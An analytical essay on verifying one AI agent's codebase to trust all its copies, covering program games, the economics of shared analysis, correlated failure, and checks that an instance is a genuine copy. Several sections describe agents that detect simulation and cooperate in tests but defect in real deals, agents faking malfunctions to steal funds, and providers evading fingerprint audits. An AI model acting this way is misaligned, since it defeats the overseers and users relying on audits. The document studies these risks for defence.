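# Verifying one AI agent to trust all its copies: reuse of analysis, pressure toward uniform populations, and correlated failure

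## Agents that read each other's code, and what counts as a copy

An AI agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, for example by booking travel, negotiating a price, or writing and running code. The same agent can run in many places at once, and each running agent is called an instance. A company that sells a purchasing agent to ten thousand customers will start at least ten thousand instances, all running the same code.

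People who deal with an AI agent have to decide how far to rely on it. With human partners, they go by reputation, contracts and past dealings. With software, somebody can also study the code and predict from it how the agent will act. This can take a lot of work, especially if the agent contains a large neural network, whose behaviour nobody can simply read off. But when ten thousand instances run the same code, one study may cover them all, which reduces the work per instance.

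Much of the theory behind this idea comes from program games, a branch of game theory in which players submit programs that can read one another before they act.

### A dilemma played by programs

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). So two players who care only about their own score both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching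 alone.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program can read the text of the other before it outputs an action, and the payoffs are the same as in the original game. This is called a program game. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by being the only one to switch. A player who switches programs also changes what the other program reads, which may change the other program's action, whereas in the original game switching to defection did not affect the other player's move.

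An exact-match program, known in the literature as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opposing program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it sustains cooperation in a game played only once.

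Cooperation is possible here but not guaranteed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize is also an equilibrium of the program game. Two players who both submit an "always defect" program are therefore in equilibrium.

### Comparing, proving, simulating

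The exact-match program compares the other program's text with its own, without working out what the other program will do. The comparison is enough because the author already knows how this text behaves when it meets itself. Of all the ways to read a counterpart, this takes by far the least computation, but it is also the most brittle. If someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions will defect on each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with its own AI manager. Each fund's software may contain code for its own causes, so the texts would differ even if both managers were willing to cooperate.

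A reader can instead ask what the other program does, and demand a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program of this kind called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation"; Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. It comes with a number k, the longest proof it will consider, and it runs like this:

1. It takes in the source code of its opponent.
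2. It goes through the possible proofs of up to k characters, looking for one which shows that the opponent cooperates when it faces DupocBot.
3. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates.
4. If the search runs out, it defects.

No opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), because DupocBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates. No such proof exists for a program that always defects, so DupocBot defects against it whatever the value of k. DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates if k is large enough to fit the simple proof, but defects if k is very small.

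For large k, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot, which seems to require a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. When Critch and colleagues put a puzzle of this kind to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

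The reason is Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, in a version that Critch (2016) worked out for proofs of limited length. Take the claim "DupocBot, facing DupocBot, cooperates". The code alone is enough to show that *if* this claim has a proof of at most k characters, then the claim is true, since DupocBot would find that proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this conditional can also prove the claim itself. In the bounded version, the proof fits within k characters once k passes some threshold, so the search succeeds and both copies cooperate.

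The theorem avoids the endless regress by using a single sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues describe the argument in four steps. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that reads "if this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate". If the agents can verify Ψ, they can also verify that both will cooperate. These agents cooperate when they verify that both will cooperate, so Ψ is true. This reasoning can itself be written out as a formal proof of Ψ, so Ψ is verified and the agents cooperate.

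The same mechanism can also lead copies to defect. Critch and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect on each other when k is large, because the prediction of defection is self-fulfilling. Identical code therefore does not guarantee good behaviour between copies, and somebody still has to find out what the code does.

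Proof search has a clear advantage over comparison because it does not depend on how the opponent's author wrote the program, but it can take a great deal of computation. The simplest search tries all strings in alphabetical order, and its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues call such a search finite but computationally impractical. They derived the programs' behavior mathematically and verified their results with a proof-checking program, but did not run the programs. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

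Critch and colleagues reply that the search time depends heavily on the order in which strings are checked. If the first string on the list is the proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself, both copies finish in a fraction of a second. Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one that somebody else has found, and every pair of copies can use the same proof.

The third way to read a program is to run it. If each program begins by running the other, however, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem by adding a small element of chance. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's illustration, his program cooperates immediately with a probability of 1%; otherwise, it simulates how the opponent behaves towards it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the simulations nest until the 1% case comes up. The innermost program then cooperates,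 and each program outside it copies that cooperation in turn. Simple arithmetic gives an average depth of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 simulations for each player. By similar arithmetic, with the payoffs above, a player who switched to "always defect" would earn 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 points instead of 3.

Simulation treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs, and it works on neural networks that nobody can interpret. Two simulating programs with different probabilities of cooperating immediately still cooperate with each other in equilibrium, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With three or more players, however, each simulation starts nearly two new ones on average, so the process can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits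 the depth of the whole tree of simulations.

In Tennenholtz's model, the time spent reading code doesn't affect payoffs, which depend only on the players' actions. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* uses a model in which payoffs shrink with the computing time used. A player in that model may decide that reading isn't worth the time, and the result of a reading becomes valuable if many players can share it.

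### The layers of a deployed agent

In the theory, a program is a single text, and "the same program" means the same text. But a deployed agent has several layers, which may come from different firms.

| Layer | What it is | Part of the codebase? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn the model's input into output | Yes |
| Program | Ordinary software around the model, which calls it and carries out the actions it chooses | Yes |
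| Standing instructions | Text that the operator places before every task | Yes |
| Tools | Search, payment and other services the agent may use | Yes, though what a tool returns is input |
| Settings | For example, how much chance enters into the model's choice of words | Yes |
| Memory | Notes an instance keeps from earlier dealings | Only if every instance starts with the same notes |
| Current input | The request, message or document at hand | No |

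The codebase is everything set before an agent receives its inputs that determines how it will respond to them. Two instances are copies if they run the same codebase, even if they receive different inputs.

A looser definition, such as "same model weights", would be easier to apply, but it would break the argument for cooperation. If a counterpart could see only an agent's weights, the agent's owner could change its standing instructions from "keep your agreements" to "break them when that benefits you" without the counterpart noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation. They call a deviation undetectable if a player can obtain any action they like by substituting a program that the other side cannot tell from the original. When both players can do this, the outcomes of the program game (again leaving aside random choices) are exactly those of the original game,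 which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The comparison therefore has to cover everything that can change an agent's conduct. Checking all these layers on a machine that belongs to someone else is a separate practical problem.

Cooper and colleagues mention that an agent's "program" may be a prompt that a human writes and a language model interprets. Two agents can easily share the prompt or the model without sharing the other, but they are copies only if they share both. Agents with the same model and different prompts may well still share weaknesses that come from the model.

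An agent's memory is hard to classify as code or input. A note that an instance saved last week ("this supplier always pays late") can steer it as strongly as an instruction from its operator. But if every such note counted as part of the codebase, hardly any two instances would remain copies for longer than a day. It therefore seems better to treat memory acquired in use as input, though an analysis of the codebase must then allow for what that memory might come to contain.

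Copies can also act differently, sometimes by design. Tennenholtz's more general construction gives every player the same program, which checks whether it is running for player 1 or player 2 and acts accordingly. A buyer's instance and a seller's instance of one negotiating agent can be copies in the same sense. A model that picks its words partly at random may also give different answers to the same question. Copies share the rule that maps inputs to behaviour, or to the probability of each behaviour.

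Agents that accept some risk may be able to cooperate without identifying each other exactly. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight simple programs. Each received a partial signal about its opponent and cooperated if the signal gave enough weight to opponents it would cooperate with. When half the weight was enough, full cooperation first became an equilibrium once signals based on behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, or once signals based on the text of the code removed 7%. When the programs had to be certain, full cooperation required complete identification. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy programs are far from large language models.

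### The question in three parts

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent is about to deal with a supplier's agent, and someone has already analyzed the supplier's codebase. An analysis is a laborious study, by reading, proof, simulation or testing, that predicts how a codebase behaves. In this case, the verdict was that the codebase cooperates in this kind of dealing.

The firm would first like to know whether that verdict also applies to the instance it is dealing with and to every other copy it will meet. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that copying is normal for software and that different people may well use copies of the same agent to act for them, so such cases will not be rare.

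If one analysis covers all copies, an agent with familiar code takes less work to verify than an equally good agent with unfamiliar code. Buyers then have a reason to choose what others already run. How strong is that reason, and can it lead to a population in which most agents are copies of each other?

In such a population, a monoculture, every copy has any flaw the analysis missed, so the copies may fail together. Examining a single instance doesn't reveal this weakness. We still need to know how likely the copies are to fail together, and how much of the saving from reusing the analysis that risk offsets.

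## Working out what one analysis is worth when it covers many copies

Whether an analysis is worth its price depends on how likely the agent is to cheat, which in turn depends on how likely users are to check, because a company has less reason to ship a cheating agent if it expects a check. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models both the cheating and the checking. In its example, one user deals with one agent and can pay to find out beforehand what it will do. Simple arithmetic on the example's numbers gives the value of an analysis that covers many copies.

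### A trust game with the option to check

A user has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, the maker, offers an AI agent to manage the money. If the agent cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which the user and the maker split equally. But the maker may have instructed the agent to defect, in which case it fakes a malfunction and sends the maker all $150,000. The user can decline the offer and leave the money in the bank.

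The maker shares the agent's source code, so the user can also simulate the agent in an isolated test environment, at a cost c, and trust it only if it cooperates there. Each pair of payoffs below lists the user's first. These payoffs, and all later amounts without a dollar sign, are in thousands of dollars.

| User's choice | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
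| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then decide | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without the last row, the user leaves and both sides get nothing, because a trusted agent earns the maker 150 by defecting and only 25 by cooperating.

Suppose the simulation now costs 7, the price of hiring a programmer. If the user always checked, the maker would always cooperate. But then the user could save the 7 by trusting without checking, and the maker could then profit by defecting. In the only stable outcome with any trust, both sides randomize their choices, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

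The maker earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not the user checks. It earns 150 by defecting if the user trusts blindly, and nothing if the user checks. The expected payoffs are equal when the probability of blind trust is 25/150, or 1/6, so the user checks by simulation with probability 5/6.

Let d be the probability that the agent defects. The user's average payoff is 25(1 − d) − 100d from trusting blindly and 25(1 − d) − c from checking. These are equal when 100d = c, so at c = 7 the agent defects with probability 7/100. The user then gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and the maker gains 25.

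The maker and the user are both better off than without simulation because the maker knows the user might check. A user who checks still does no better on average than one who doesn't.

Putting d = c/100 into the user's gain gives 25 − 1.25c, which falls to zero at c = 20. If the analysis costs more than that, the user does better by walking out. The same limit follows from the value of a check, which is highest when the agent defects 20% of the time. At that rate, blind trust is worth nothing on average, because the expected gain (25 × 0.8) equals the expected loss (100 × 0.2), and a check raises the user's payoff to 20 before its cost is subtracted. At any other rate a check adds less, so it is never worth more than 20.

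The same steps work for other stakes. If the user gains g from an honest deal and loses L from a dishonest one, the limit is gL/(g + L), which here is 25 × 100/125 = 20. However large L is, the limit stays below g, because the user can always walk away and lose nothing.

The game also has equilibria without trust. If the agent is almost certain to defect, the user walks out without checking, and the maker then has nothing to gain by cooperating. At c = 7, this holds if the agent defects with a probability of at least 72%, since below that the expected gain from checking exceeds c (25 × 0.28 = 7). Lowering c narrows this range but doesn't remove it, because a user who is sure that the agent will defect has no reason to check, however small c is. A low c therefore allows trust without guaranteeing it.

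### Spreading the cost over copies

Kovařík and colleagues don't consider copies, so the rest of this calculation extends their example. Suppose an analysis costs C = 700, or $700,000, far above the limit for a single deal, but the user is dealing with n copies of the agent. The maker wrote the code once, so the copies either all cooperate or all defect, and one analysis covers them all.

The stakes are now n times as high, so the user can gain 25n or lose 100n, and the maker earns 25n by cooperating or 150n by defecting. The user's two options are equally good when 100n × d = C, which gives d = C/(100n). The maker's options are equally good when 25n = 150n × t, where t is the probability of blind trust. The n cancels, so t is still 1/6.

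A single deal with an analysis cost of C/n gives exactly the same answers as a deal with n times the stakes and an analysis cost of C. Every payoff in the larger game is n times the payoff in the smaller one, and multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number never changes which option is best. The amortized cost is c = C/n.

With C = 700, the amortized cost per copy falls to the limit of 20 at n = 35. With fewer copies, nobody pays for the analysis, which puts rare codebases at a disadvantage. At n = 100, the amortized cost is 7, as in the original example.

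| Copies covered (n) | Cost per copy (c) | Probability that the agent defects | User's gain per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 16.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.7% | 24.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.07% | 24.91 |

The user's gain per copy rises quickly at first and then levels off. With n copies it is 25 − 875/n, which reaches half its limit of 25 at 70 copies. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 adds less than 0.8 per copy.

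The break-even number depends heavily on the stakes. In a purchase of office supplies, the buyer might gain $25 from an honest deal and lose $100 from a dishonest one. The analysis is worth at most $20 per deal, so a $700,000 analysis has to cover at least 35,000 deals to break even.

### What cheaper analysis leaves unchanged

In this game, the user checks each codebase with probability 5/6 at every analysis cost up to 20. That rate depends only on the maker's payoffs (25 against 150), which don't include the cost of analysis. As the cost falls, users keep checking at the same rate and makers defect less. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of breakpoints, a change in the cost of simulation leaves the simulating player's strategy the same and shifts the other player's strategy in proportion.

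Users would check more only if the maker had more to gain from defecting. If defecting brought in 300 instead of 150, the probability of blind trust would fall to 1/12.

The expected loss from unchecked defection doesn't shrink either. The user suffers this loss when two things happen together: the user trusts blindly (probability 1/6) and the agent defects (probability C/(100n)). The loss is then 100 on each of the n copies. Multiplying the three gives

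1/6 × C/(100n) × 100n = C/6,

which is about 117 for C = 700. The number of copies cancels out. But the same average can come from very different risks:

| Copies covered (n) | Probability of unchecked defection | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 3.33% | 3,500 |
| 100 | 1.17% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0117% | 1,000,000 |

With 10,000 copies, there is roughly a 1 in 8,600 chance of losing a billion dollars at once. If 10,000 users had one copy each, each would face the same chance of losing $100,000 and would be safer than at n = 100. An insurer who covered them all would be worse off, because all 10,000 claims would arrive together.

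If 10,000 agents came from independent makers instead, and each defected and was blindly trusted at the same rates, a little over one deal would go wrong on average. The expected loss would again be about 117, but a much larger loss would be very unlikely. This scenario would require an analysis that costs only $70 per codebase, however, and the cost was that low because copies shared it.

None of these losses involve a mistake in the analysis. They come from the one time in six when nobody carries it out.

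A simple remedy is for the user to bind itself to analysing every codebase before relying on it, perhaps because an insurer insists. The maker would then always cooperate, and the user's total gain would be 25n − C instead of 25n − 1.25C. With C = 700, the rule is worth 175 to the user, and it also eliminates the billion-dollar loss. The rule is hard to keep, because once everybody expects the maker to cooperate, each analysis looks like a waste of money and somebody will suggest skipping the next one.

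### What an analysis costs in practice

The figure of 700 is illustrative, but recent estimates suggest it is reasonable for a serious study. Costs vary greatly with the kind of analysis.

Running an agent through standard tests is cheap. Evaluating one agent on eight public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) costs a median of roughly $800 in fees to model providers, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass through a common set of programming tasks, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive combination of model and benchmark it lists. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers ran agents 21,730 times for about $40,000, or just under $2 per run. These figures are uncertain, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs shown on a leaderboard differed by a factor of up to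 11.7 from estimates based on the amount of text the models processed.

At $800, an analysis would be worth buying in the trust game for a single copy. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can complete a task, and a user in the trust game needs to know whether the agent would steal the money. An agent that scores well on programming tasks might still steal it. A useful verdict therefore costs at least as much as a benchmark run.

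Audits cost much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies. It estimates that the first level, which matches the best current practice, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements, would cost about $1 million or more. The top two levels would cost several million dollars a year, and nobody can yet carry them out. The researchers stress that all these estimates are very uncertain and that spreading costs may lower them. The comparison with the trust game is also loose, since these audits examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models, but one audit may support verdicts on several of the company's codebases.

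A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is the most demanding kind of analysis. The classic example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost of its proof at about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, or $350 per line, about $3 million in total. NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation behind seL4, counted 25 person-years and $6 million for the whole project, including general tools the team had to build first, and estimated that a repeat would take 6 person-years. Even the full $6 million was far less than the $87 million it gave for a conventional high-level security certification.

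AI systems can now write many such proofs, which changes what they cost. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate results) in the core of Iris, a framework for proving programs correct, and had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of computing, 79% of them at the first attempt, without help from a human expert. A separate program checked each proof, so nobody had to trust the model. The researchers used a flat-rate subscription, and the paper gives no cost in dollars. Humans had already written the definitions and the lemmas, so the experiment leaves out the work of deciding what to prove.

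*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates a price of $0.9 million to $1.8 million for the seL4 proof by multiplying its number of statements by $12.60, the average cost per problem of one AI proof-writing system. This is an extrapolation, and other systems the paper lists cost roughly $50 to $1,000 per problem. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests AI models on proofs about systems software, the cost per task ranged from $0.52, for a setup that solved 56% of the tasks, to $52, for a stronger model in a harder setting. One failed attempt cost more than $500.

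Dividing these costs by the limit of $20,000 per copy gives the number of copies at which each analysis would start to pay in the trust game:

| Analysis | Reported cost | Copies needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight benchmarks | about $800 | 1 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| Audit, first level | $300,000–600,000 | 15–30 | Brundage and colleagues |
| Audit, second level | $1 million or more | 50 or more | Brundage and colleagues |
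| Machine-written proof on the scale of seL4 | $0.9–1.8 million | about 45–90 | Xu and colleagues |
| Human-written proof of seL4 | about $3 million | about 150 | *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* |

In the office-supplies example, where the stakes are a thousand times smaller, the same analyses would need a thousand times as many deals, except the benchmark run, which would need 40. The proofs also cover only ordinary software. They could show, for example, that the program around a model never sends a payment without approval, but no proof on this scale exists for the behaviour of a large neural network.

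A firm with 100 deals can pay for one analysis and use the verdict 100 times. If 100 separate users have one deal each, none will pay $700,000 alone, and each would rather read a verdict the others have paid for, so someone has to collect the money from them.

In the trust game, the maker earns 25 per deal if analysis costs less than 20 and nothing if it costs more, so it has good reason to bring the cost below 20 but no reason to reduce it further. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, suggest that a maker might design an agent that is easier to understand, or subsidise the analysis. They add that a user who receives a subsidy will always have a reason to put in less than full effort and keep the difference. If the maker pays an auditor instead, the auditor may become dependent on the company it examines,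 and Brundage and colleagues call for payment models that reduce this dependence.

### Verdicts that expire

A verdict holds for one codebase. If the maker changes the model, the standing instructions or the tools, the result is a new codebase, and the old verdict may no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

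This limits how many deals a single analysis can cover. What counts is the number of deals between one update and the next, however many copies are running. If the maker updates the agent u times a year and the user has N deals a year, the cost per deal is c = C × u/N. For C = 700 and 3,500 deals a year, the same arithmetic as before gives:

| Updates | Deals per verdict | Cost per deal (c) | Probability that the agent defects | User's gain per deal |
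|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 292 | 2.4 | 2.4% | 22 |
| Weekly | 67 | 10.4 | 10.4% | 12 |
| Daily | about 10 | 73 | n/a | 0 (user walks out) |

The limit of 20 corresponds to 100 updates a year, or one every three to four days. Each new version adds an expected loss of C/6 from unchecked defection, so moving from monthly to weekly updates also raises the yearly total from 1,400 to about 6,100.

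The calculation assumes that every update needs a new analysis, which is too pessimistic for conventional software. When the seL4 team added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, updating the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort. If analyzing each daily update in the example took 17% of the effort of a full analysis, the cost per deal would fall from 73 to about 12.4, which is under the limit.

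An earlier analysis can also reduce the work needed for later ones. The seL4 team built on their first proof to prove that the kernel keeps the data of different programs confidential. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that this took about 41 person-months, against an estimated 20 person-years or more if they had worked directly from the code. But repeated small changes add to the work. Xu and colleagues count about 70,000 statements to prove for the seL4 kernel, but about 140,000 over the project's whole history, because the researchers kept revising the code and its specification.

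It is doubtful whether these savings carry over to neural networks. A programmer who edits one function knows which parts of a proof depend on it, but further training can change the weights throughout a model, and there is no established way to tell which conclusions about the old version still hold. An agent's program and tools are probably easier to re-analyse than its model, so a developer who wants those conclusions to last could update the program and tools often and the model rarely.

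### What the game takes for granted

All of these numbers depend on several assumptions in the original model, most importantly that the agent cannot detect the simulation, or at least cannot react to it. An agent that could detect the simulation and react to it would cooperate in the test and defect in the real deal, making the analysis worthless. Some AI agents do behave differently when they are being tested. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem because the simple programs they study receive the same kind of input in a simulation as in a real run, so nothing distinguishes the two. Kovařík and colleagues expect the problem to be harder to avoid as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable.

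These calculations also assume that the analysis is never wrong. If it misses a defecting agent with probability m, the maker sometimes gets away with defecting even when the user checks, so the user has to check more often to deter it. At m = 10%, the user must check about 93% of the time instead of 83%. Once m passes 1/6, even checking every time is not enough. The maker then expects more than 150/6 = 25 from defecting, which beats cooperating, and the trusting equilibrium disappears. These numbers again depend on the example's payoffs, but they show why a cheap test that misses many defecting agents can't replace a good analysis, however many copies share it.

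Another assumption is that the user always makes the best choice after seeing the result. This matters a great deal if the agent acts partly at random. In the original model, a simulation predicts the agent's exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues consider a user who learns only the probabilities. Suppose the agent cooperates 99% of the time. A user who has already paid for the analysis will still trust it, because the deal is profitable on average. The maker can therefore lower the rate further, down to 80% with the payoffs above, where the user's expected gain is 25 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = 0.

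At that point the user can't recover the cost of the analysis, no matter how small it is. The paper proves that this kind of simulation doesn't help in any game where the agent can observe what the user has done before it acts. Dividing the cost among 10,000 copies makes no difference, because the analysis still gains the user nothing.

The researchers also found a version of the game in which sharing the cost of simulation among copies does help. In this version, the user can choose partial trust without the agent knowing, for example by holding the money in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. If the agent cooperates, each side earns 20 under full trust and 10 under partial trust. If it defects, the user loses 100 under full trust and 25 under partial trust. When the agent's rate of cooperation falls below about 88%, the user switches from full to partial trust, and the maker loses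 income. In equilibrium, the maker mostly supplies an agent that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. The share of agents that always defect is proportional to the cost of simulation, so splitting that cost among copies makes them rarer.

A user who could commit to rejecting any agent that cooperates less than 100% of the time would also solve the problem, because the maker would then have no reason to lower the rate slightly. Individual users may find it hard to turn down a profitable deal to keep to such a rule, but a large firm or an industry body might manage it.

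Simulation doesn't always help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it can make both sides better off when a lack of trust is the only obstacle and the cost is low enough. But they also describe two business partners, one of whom protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the other partner could easily simulate the choice of password, the first would refuse to start the business, and both would lose. A verdict on a single question, such as whether an agent keeps its agreements, reveals much less than full access to the agent, so a maker with trade secrets might agree to the verdict but refuse full access.

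Finally, the model assumes that the user deals with the same agent it simulated. The researchers list this as a limitation, since the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. If one analysis is to cover thousands of copies, the user has to be able to rule out both for every copy it meets, with much less work than a new analysis would take.

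## Checking that an instance really is a copy

A firm that relies on a verdict about a codebase deals with an instance running on somebody else's computer. If that instance runs different code from what the analysts studied, the verdict helps the maker cheat the thousands of users who rely on it. But an expensive check on each instance would use up the savings from sharing the analysis. With 10,000 copies, the $700,000 analysis came to $70 per copy, so a check that cost another $70 would double the cost per copy.

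### Names and fingerprints

Most people who use a language model over the internet send a request to a named model and get text back, with nothing to show which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed. The provider can answer with a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights with fewer digits (quantization), drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or cut the time the model spends reasoning.

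*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match those of the original weights. Some mismatches are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely words and went unnoticed for weeks. Many providers also offer an alias such as "latest", which always points to the newest version, so a verdict tied to that alias stops applying, without notice, at the next update.

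A buyer who can't see the code can still study the answers. Bruckner's method relies on the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random, and that each has its own favourites:

1. The auditor asks a trusted copy of the model ten trivial questions in four languages, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", many times each, and counts the answers.
2. The auditor puts the same questions to the service under test.
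3. The auditor calculates how far apart the two sets of answer frequencies are.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the auditor accepts that the service runs the model it claims to run.

Bruckner collected such fingerprints from 165 models for $34.44, or $0.21 each. At the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, both error rates were 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 question-language combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both rates rose to 10.6%.

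If 100 of 10,000 instances are fakes, the method's 7.3% error rate means it catches about 93 of them and also rejects about 720 genuine copies. Nearly nine out of ten alarms are false, so an alarm is only a reason to look more closely.

Other tests make fewer errors. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), audits of 250 requests distinguished honest service from substitution for all 240 pairings of 16 models, including models from the same family. *KBF* (2026), which asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions tested and rejected no honest service. It also found that 7 of 28 services from real resellers did not match the claimed model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, notes that even a match with another specific model is evidence of substitution but not proof.

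These tests identify a model, which is only one layer of a codebase. *KBF* still worked when the software around the model changed, which is useful for catching resellers but also means that an agent with the right model and new instructions to steal would pass the test.

A dishonest provider can also try to beat the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers providers that send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. If that share is 2%, an audit of 250 requests will contain about five substituted answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports earlier findings that fingerprints miss quantized versions of the right model. Bruckner argues that to imitate a model's answers to arbitrary simple questions, a provider would in effect have to run the model. But *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a cheaper method, training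 a weaker model to reproduce the fingerprint.

### Comparing an instance with its neighbours

An auditor without a trusted copy can compare instances that are supposed to be the same. On the Gaia network, people run AI models on their own computers, called nodes, and offer them to the public. Nodes form groups called domains, and every node in a domain should run the same model with the same knowledge base, a store of documents the model draws on. A popular domain can have over 1,000 nodes. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, propose that validators repeatedly ask all the nodes in a domain the same questions and flag any node whose answers lie far from the rest. A flagged node could lose its rewards or its deposit.

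To test the idea, they set up three nodes of their own with different models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B) and asked each one 20 factual questions, 25 times each. Another model turned every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, so the team could measure distances between answers. They report that the distance between two models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the spread within one model's answers.

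These ratios are too high. The paper gives a scatter of 0.0062 and distances of 0.156 to 0.314, so the ratios should be 25 to 51. The two measures are also on different scales. By the paper's formulas, the distance adds up the differences over all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average per number. On the distance scale, a single answer scatters by about 0.0062 × √1536 ≈ 0.24, roughly as much as the models differ. Averages of 25 answers scatter less, and two nodes running the same model would typically be about 0.07 apart. The different models were about two to four and a half times that far apart, so the method can probably distinguish them, but with much less room for error than the paper claims.

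In a second test, two nodes ran the same model with different knowledge bases, one about Paris and one about London. The average distance was 0.086, with a scatter of 0.0072. By the same arithmetic, two identical nodes with that much scatter would be about 0.08 apart, so the test may hardly have distinguished the Paris node from the London node.

None of the nodes in these experiments was a real cheat. The method also assumes that most nodes in a domain are honest. If most of them ran the wrong model, the validators would flag the honest ones.

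### Hashes and the false copy

An auditor with access to the files can do much better by comparing cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Two parties can therefore compare files of hundreds of gigabytes by comparing 64 characters, with a negligible chance of a false match. The hash has to cover every layer of the codebase, not only the weights.

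A match proves that two files are identical, but it doesn't show which file a machine is running. An agent can hand over the honest code, or its hash, and run something else, or it can run the honest code today and replace it tomorrow. Exact-match programs avoid this problem only because the rules of a program game give each program the other's true text. In practice, the more trustworthy the code looks, the more a dishonest agent gains by showing it.

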